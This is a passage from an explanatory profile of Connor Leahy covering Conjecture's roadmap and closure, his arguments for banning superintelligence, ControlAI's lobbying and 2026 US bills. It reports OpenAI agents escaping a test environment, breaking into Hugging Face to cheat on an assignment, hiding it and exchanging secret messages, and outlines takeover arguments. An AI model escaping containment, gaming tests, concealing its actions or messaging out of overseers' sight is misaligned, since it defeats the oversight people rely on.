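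They also blamed him for helping to create Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company's founder recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's chat server. Conjecture replied that the race had a simpler cause, which was that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic wanted to build superintelligence, and that anyone worried about a race should push for a ban. The two sides did disagree about strategy, but this reply did not answer the charge about Stability AI.

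The critics raised concerns about Conjecture's governance and the commercial pressure on it. As they understood it, the founders held most of the voting shares and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. They argued that if a product succeeded, competitors with stronger models could copy it, and Conjecture would then have to train stronger models itself or pay a rival for access. They wanted an outside board to take over the voting power if the company grew past some threshold or AGI seemed close. Conjecture's reply did not address either concern. The company said that most of the critique came from confidential talks in August 2022 with about fifteen people who advised on grants, and with FTX's charitable fund. The critics denied this and said that more than 90 percent of the critique rested on public information and their own views.

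A commenter who considered Leahy a colleague was not convinced by the attack on his character, but agreed that the published research gave little reason to recommend Conjecture. The public evidence roughly supports that view.

### From research to software, and the closure

Conjecture released its first public product, a transcription program called Verbalize, in early 2023. The critics thought it was easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives. By February 2024, Leahy reported a staff of 20 and the first corporate customers for CoEm. He presented CoEm as the breakthrough the company had been looking for and as something businesses wanted to buy.

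Ten months later, the breakthrough had become a distant goal. In *Conjecture: A Roadmap for Cognitive Software*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) planned five phases for 2025 and beyond, and cognitive emulation was the last. They argued that in most engineering, people have to understand a thing before they can make it much more powerful, whereas AI developers can get a stronger system by adding data and computing power, without understanding it any better. They wanted to bring back the habits of good software engineering, in which people can read, test and repair each part.

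The first phase was Tactics, an online platform where a programmer could turn one line of instructions to a language model into a working service. The second was CTAC, a programming language with language models built in. It borrowed from Ltac, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, in which one keyword can try a step and undo everything if the step fails. Both existed by December 2024, though Leahy and Alfour called CTAC "an early proof of concept".

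In the third phase, Conjecture aimed to have the system do more tasks while people could still follow what it was doing. It modeled this phase on Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them for harder tasks. The approach was attractive because people can read such programs, but Voyager also accumulated clumsy, overlapping ones, such as a program for catching exactly five fish. Conjecture wanted people to be able to review programs before they ran, pause them while they ran, and trace afterwards what had happened.

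The fourth phase addressed a problem that affected the whole plan. Each building block still contained a language model whose workings nobody could understand, however tidy the software around it. Leahy and Alfour admitted that they could not know everything an already trained model had learned, and reverse-engineering it seemed hopeless to them. They imagined an "empty language model" that would learn patterns of reasoning first and facts only later, one at a time, with engineers checking what it concluded from each. They could not afford to build one, so they worked on fine-tuning existing models and called that research "highly speculative". Without a solution, CoEm could limit what a system was allowed to do but could not give its founders the full understanding they wanted.

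In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective that the project was ending, and he joined ControlAI. Conjecture's earlier posts describe a shortage of money for alignment, several abandoned research directions and a central experiment it could not afford. But the roadmap came fifteen months before the closure, when Conjecture was still looking for users and funders, so these difficulties don't necessarily explain why the company ended.

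## How did he become a campaigner against superintelligence, and what does he do now?

Leahy had been campaigning for three years by the time Conjecture closed. He posts on X as @NPCollapse and joins long arguments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. He also writes a Substack newsletter, *Expedition to the Far Lands*, where he announced the closure. Most people who know his views have probably heard them rather than read them, since he has given dozens of hours of podcast interviews and appeared on CNN, the BBC and Fox News.

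In February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was threatening its users, Leahy told TIME, "These systems, as they become more powerful, are not becoming less alien." He said developers were only putting a mask with a smiley face on them, and an unexpected prompt could make it slip. The remark, typical of his manner, was a criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. A model may score well because it is reliably helpful or because it has learned what raters like. Raters see only its answers, so nobody can tell which is true until the model meets a situation that nobody rated.

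The image fits the simulator idea Conjecture had published the year before, in which the polite assistant is one of many characters a model can produce. But the image also suggests a creature with its own face behind the mask, which the simulator idea does not.

### The argument for a ban

The fullest version of his case is *The Compendium*, a text of more than 100 pages that Leahy, Alfour and colleagues published in 2024 for readers who know nothing about AI. The other three authors were Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. Leahy has said that he decided it should exist and roped the others in, but that he probably did not contribute the most. The argument runs roughly like this:

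1. Developers now make AI stronger mainly by spending more, without having to wait for new insights. Big technology companies are paying for a race to AGI, and governments will soon join them.
2. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that could show where this stops. The best guide is what people can observe, which is AI passing one human benchmark after another.
3. Once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can do AI research too. It then quickly becomes superintelligent.
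4. People could not control such a system, and it would not have to hate them to destroy them. Humans have wiped out many species simply by remaking the world for their own purposes.
5. Living safely alongside it would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and there is probably not enough time. So humanity has to stop the race and build institutions that can govern the technology worldwide.

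The first three steps look stronger now than in 2024. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released a model called Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

The fourth step is harder to establish. One reader of *The Compendium* objected that the more powerful party is not always the one in control: one driver can steer an enormous truck, and most generals who have the weapons to overthrow their governments don't. A second reader answered that a general needs many people to go along with a coup, and any of them might report him. A third pointed out that a model can run as millions of copies with very similar aims, and that these copies would cooperate much more easily than soldiers do.

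The first reader also thought that current systems understand their instructions too well to turn on the people giving them. Events in the summer of 2026 count against this. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide what they had done, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. The agents therefore understood the instructions and broke them anyway, although they did so only to cheat on a test, which is far less drastic than remaking the world.

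Leahy disagreed with people who accept most of this but conclude that a careful group should build a "safe" superintelligence first. In a LessWrong discussion of plans for safety researchers to secretly build an aligned AI and use it to stop everyone else, he objected that the group would be exposing its neighbours to a risk of death without asking them, which he counted as a form of violence. He thought it would be morally very different if a majority had voted to take the risk. He did not object to the secrecy, since he thinks some information should stay private.

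His position on this has hardened since 2022, when people asked how they could trust Conjecture with such a system and he replied that an interpretable, aligned AGI in the hands of any person or organisation would be "a tremendous win". His earlier and current positions are compatible, because the earlier one is about which outcome is better and the current one is about who may gamble on it. But his current position rules out much of what he seemed to welcome in 2022.

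In another LessWrong comment, Leahy wrote only that his "p(doom)", the probability he gives to AI ending in disaster, was high. His first choice for government action was a cap on computing power, which would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set number of calculations. He also listed strict liability for developers, a worldwide moratorium, and a single international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

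Leahy did not think a cap would stop progress, but he said it would gain time. AI improves because developers use more computing power and find better software, and a cap holds back only the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these doubles the effective power behind the best model every year. That power would grow 64-fold in three years without a cap and 8-fold with one. Developers would eventually reach the same point through better software, so a cap makes sense only if people use the extra years for something, such as research on control or an international agreement.

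### "If we don't, others will"

In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, host Gus Docker raised the AI companies' argument that a careful developer should build AGI first because others are racing to build it and may do so unsafely. Leahy answered that the people who make this argument "are the exact people that are going to kill us".

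He granted that racing may be rational for each company. If one drops out, another that cares less takes its place, and people who are worried enough to refuse the work don't stay in those jobs. But he thought a company leader who really felt trapped would go to the president, the UN and every newspaper that would listen, and ask for help stopping all the companies at once.

Docker pointed out that some of these leaders had gone to the US government. Leahy replied that they wanted voluntary commitments and technical standards they could write themselves, and were stalling, as tobacco companies once had. Docker thought the comparison might not hold, because tobacco companies only wanted money and some AI developers believe they are making a beautiful world. Leahy agreed. He divided the people driving the race into utopists, big technology companies, accelerationists who think all technology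 is good, a few zealots who want AI to replace humanity, and opportunists. This division is more accurate than the tobacco comparison, but it also weakens it, because utopists think that stopping would deprive humanity of a great deal.

Leahy's answer to Docker is reasonable advice for the head of a company, but it doesn't cover what a government should do if a rival country refuses to stop. He went further in an August 2026 interview, which Ashby (2026) summarised in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*. (The title calls Leahy a whistleblower, but he was discussing an incident at OpenAI, where he has not worked.) He said that superintelligence "is not a weapon or tool - it's an adversary", and that any nation that builds it will be destroyed, whether or not it builds it first.

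If he is right, no country gains by building superintelligence first, and a government would have reason to stop even if its rivals went on. But a government would have to be almost certain that nobody can control the system to accept this. One that thinks it has a fair chance of control, and fears what a rival would do with the same power, will want to be first. President Trump took that view at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, saying "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

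Leahy also wants to quarrel openly with other people who warn about extinction. He told Docker that policymakers in Washington hear from AI safety groups that the technology could kill everyone, ask whether they should ban it, and are baffled when the answer is no. He said he wanted to "drive a wedge" between people who oppose building AGI and people who accept it if the right company builds it, and he placed Anthropic, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement near the second group. He thought he was free to say so because his money didn't really depend on anyone. That claim was questionable because his company had venture capital investors, though he was not criticising them.

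### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

His public demands grew over time. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, which asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. In May he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave the statement weight by signing it too, which they could do because it did not ask them to stop doing anything.

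That November the British government invited Leahy to the first AI Safety Summit. Before the summit, he told the Guardian that it risked achieving very little. He argued that if people build systems better than humans at politics, business and science and do not control them, "then the future belongs to them, not us". He was already working with ControlAI to persuade governments to pause AGI development, and he accused the large AI companies of trying to escape regulation.

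In January 2024 he told TIME that governments should begin by regulating deepfakes, realistic machine-made pictures, video or audio of real people. This was a much smaller request, and easier to explain to voters who had seen a deepfake. It also reversed his approach in 2019, when he wanted to publish GPT-2 so that people would learn to live with convincing fakes.

He later gave evidence to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons, during the Parliament that opened in 2025. According to ControlAI's biography of him, he has also briefed the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore on extinction risk.

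### ControlAI

ControlAI's website lists Andrea Miotti, one of Leahy's co-authors on *The Compendium*, as its founder and chief executive. Leahy's biography there credits him with founding only EleutherAI and Conjecture, though some accounts call him a co-founder of ControlAI. He advised ControlAI before becoming its US Director in March 2026. In late 2024 he called it Conjecture's "sister org" and said he often worked with it. He had also discussed *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for regulating superintelligence, with policymakers in several countries.

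ControlAI briefs lawmakers one at a time, helps voters write to them, and supplies journalists and video makers with material. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. More than 125 British lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones support the campaign. The British supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

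In the United States, ControlAI has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025 and helped people send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. Leahy now leads this work, but it began months before he took over, and the figures don't show how much of it happened under him. The briefing count also combines members with their staff, so far fewer than 100 members may have been briefed.

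ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence that would bind American companies and China alike. It refuses to support policies that do not address extinction risk, and gives a moratorium on AI data centres as an example. By that rule, it could not now support a law that dealt only with deepfakes.

ControlAI also accepts measures well short of a ban. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives, and ControlAI was among the groups that backed it, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model and would require companies to maintain the technical ability to do so. By Leahy's own argument, a superintelligence would work around such a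 switch, but it could well help with agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a bill much closer to what Leahy wants. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

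The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. After that, a company would have to submit its plans to the department before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor the most advanced models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and an individual could face up to 20 years in prison. The government would also have to seek agreements with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

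All this depends on what counts as superintelligence, which the sponsors have described in different ways. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". But Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

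The word "match" makes the definition much broader, because a system that only equals people is AGI, not what most people mean by superintelligence. The summary also does not specify whether the system must match an average person or an expert. If Brockman was right about Astra, the bill would have outlawed a product that OpenAI released on the day the sponsors announced the bill. ControlAI defines superintelligence far more narrowly, as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation.

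If AGI quickly turns itself into superintelligence, as *The Compendium* argues, a law that takes effect only at superintelligence comes too late, which is a reason for a low threshold. But then the sponsors should say they want to ban AGI, because many people who would support a ban on superintelligence might not support that.

The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include an AI's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Any chatbot that can play a character who lies has some ability to deceive, so regulators would need to decide how much of that ability to allow.

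It is unclear whether ControlAI helped write the bill. Sanders' announcement does not mention the group, whereas Lieu's office listed it among the supporters of the Kill Switch Act. ControlAI had spent more than a year briefing Congress and had helped voters ask for a law of this type, so it may well have made the idea more familiar. But the announcement emphasized a more immediate reason for the bill, which was that OpenAI agents had sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

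The partnership would be uneasy in any case. Sanders also campaigns against data centres, a cause ControlAI declines to join. And ControlAI calls itself strictly non-partisan, while Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and Sanders is the best-known progressive in the Senate. Leahy talks to both sides. He has appeared on Fox News, and on 27 September the New York Post quoted him on AI models "doing things they were told not to do", some of which he thought might be crimes. Two days later he was the guest on *Safeguarding AI with Connor Leahy*, an episode of The Practivist Pod, whose hosts run groups that campaign for Democrats.

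The bill's prospects are poor. Forkast noted that it had no number, committee or list of cosponsors when its sponsors announced it, and Roll Call reported that it still had no number when they unveiled it on 23 September. That week Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His administration had just co-hosted a G20 meeting where all the members endorsed principles discouraging new AI-specific regulators.

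Some people who share Leahy's worry had reservations about the proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that others, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, a concern similar to Docker's question. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their proposal, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams described as relying on voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

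Sanders and Casar also have little time. If their bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and would have to be reintroduced.
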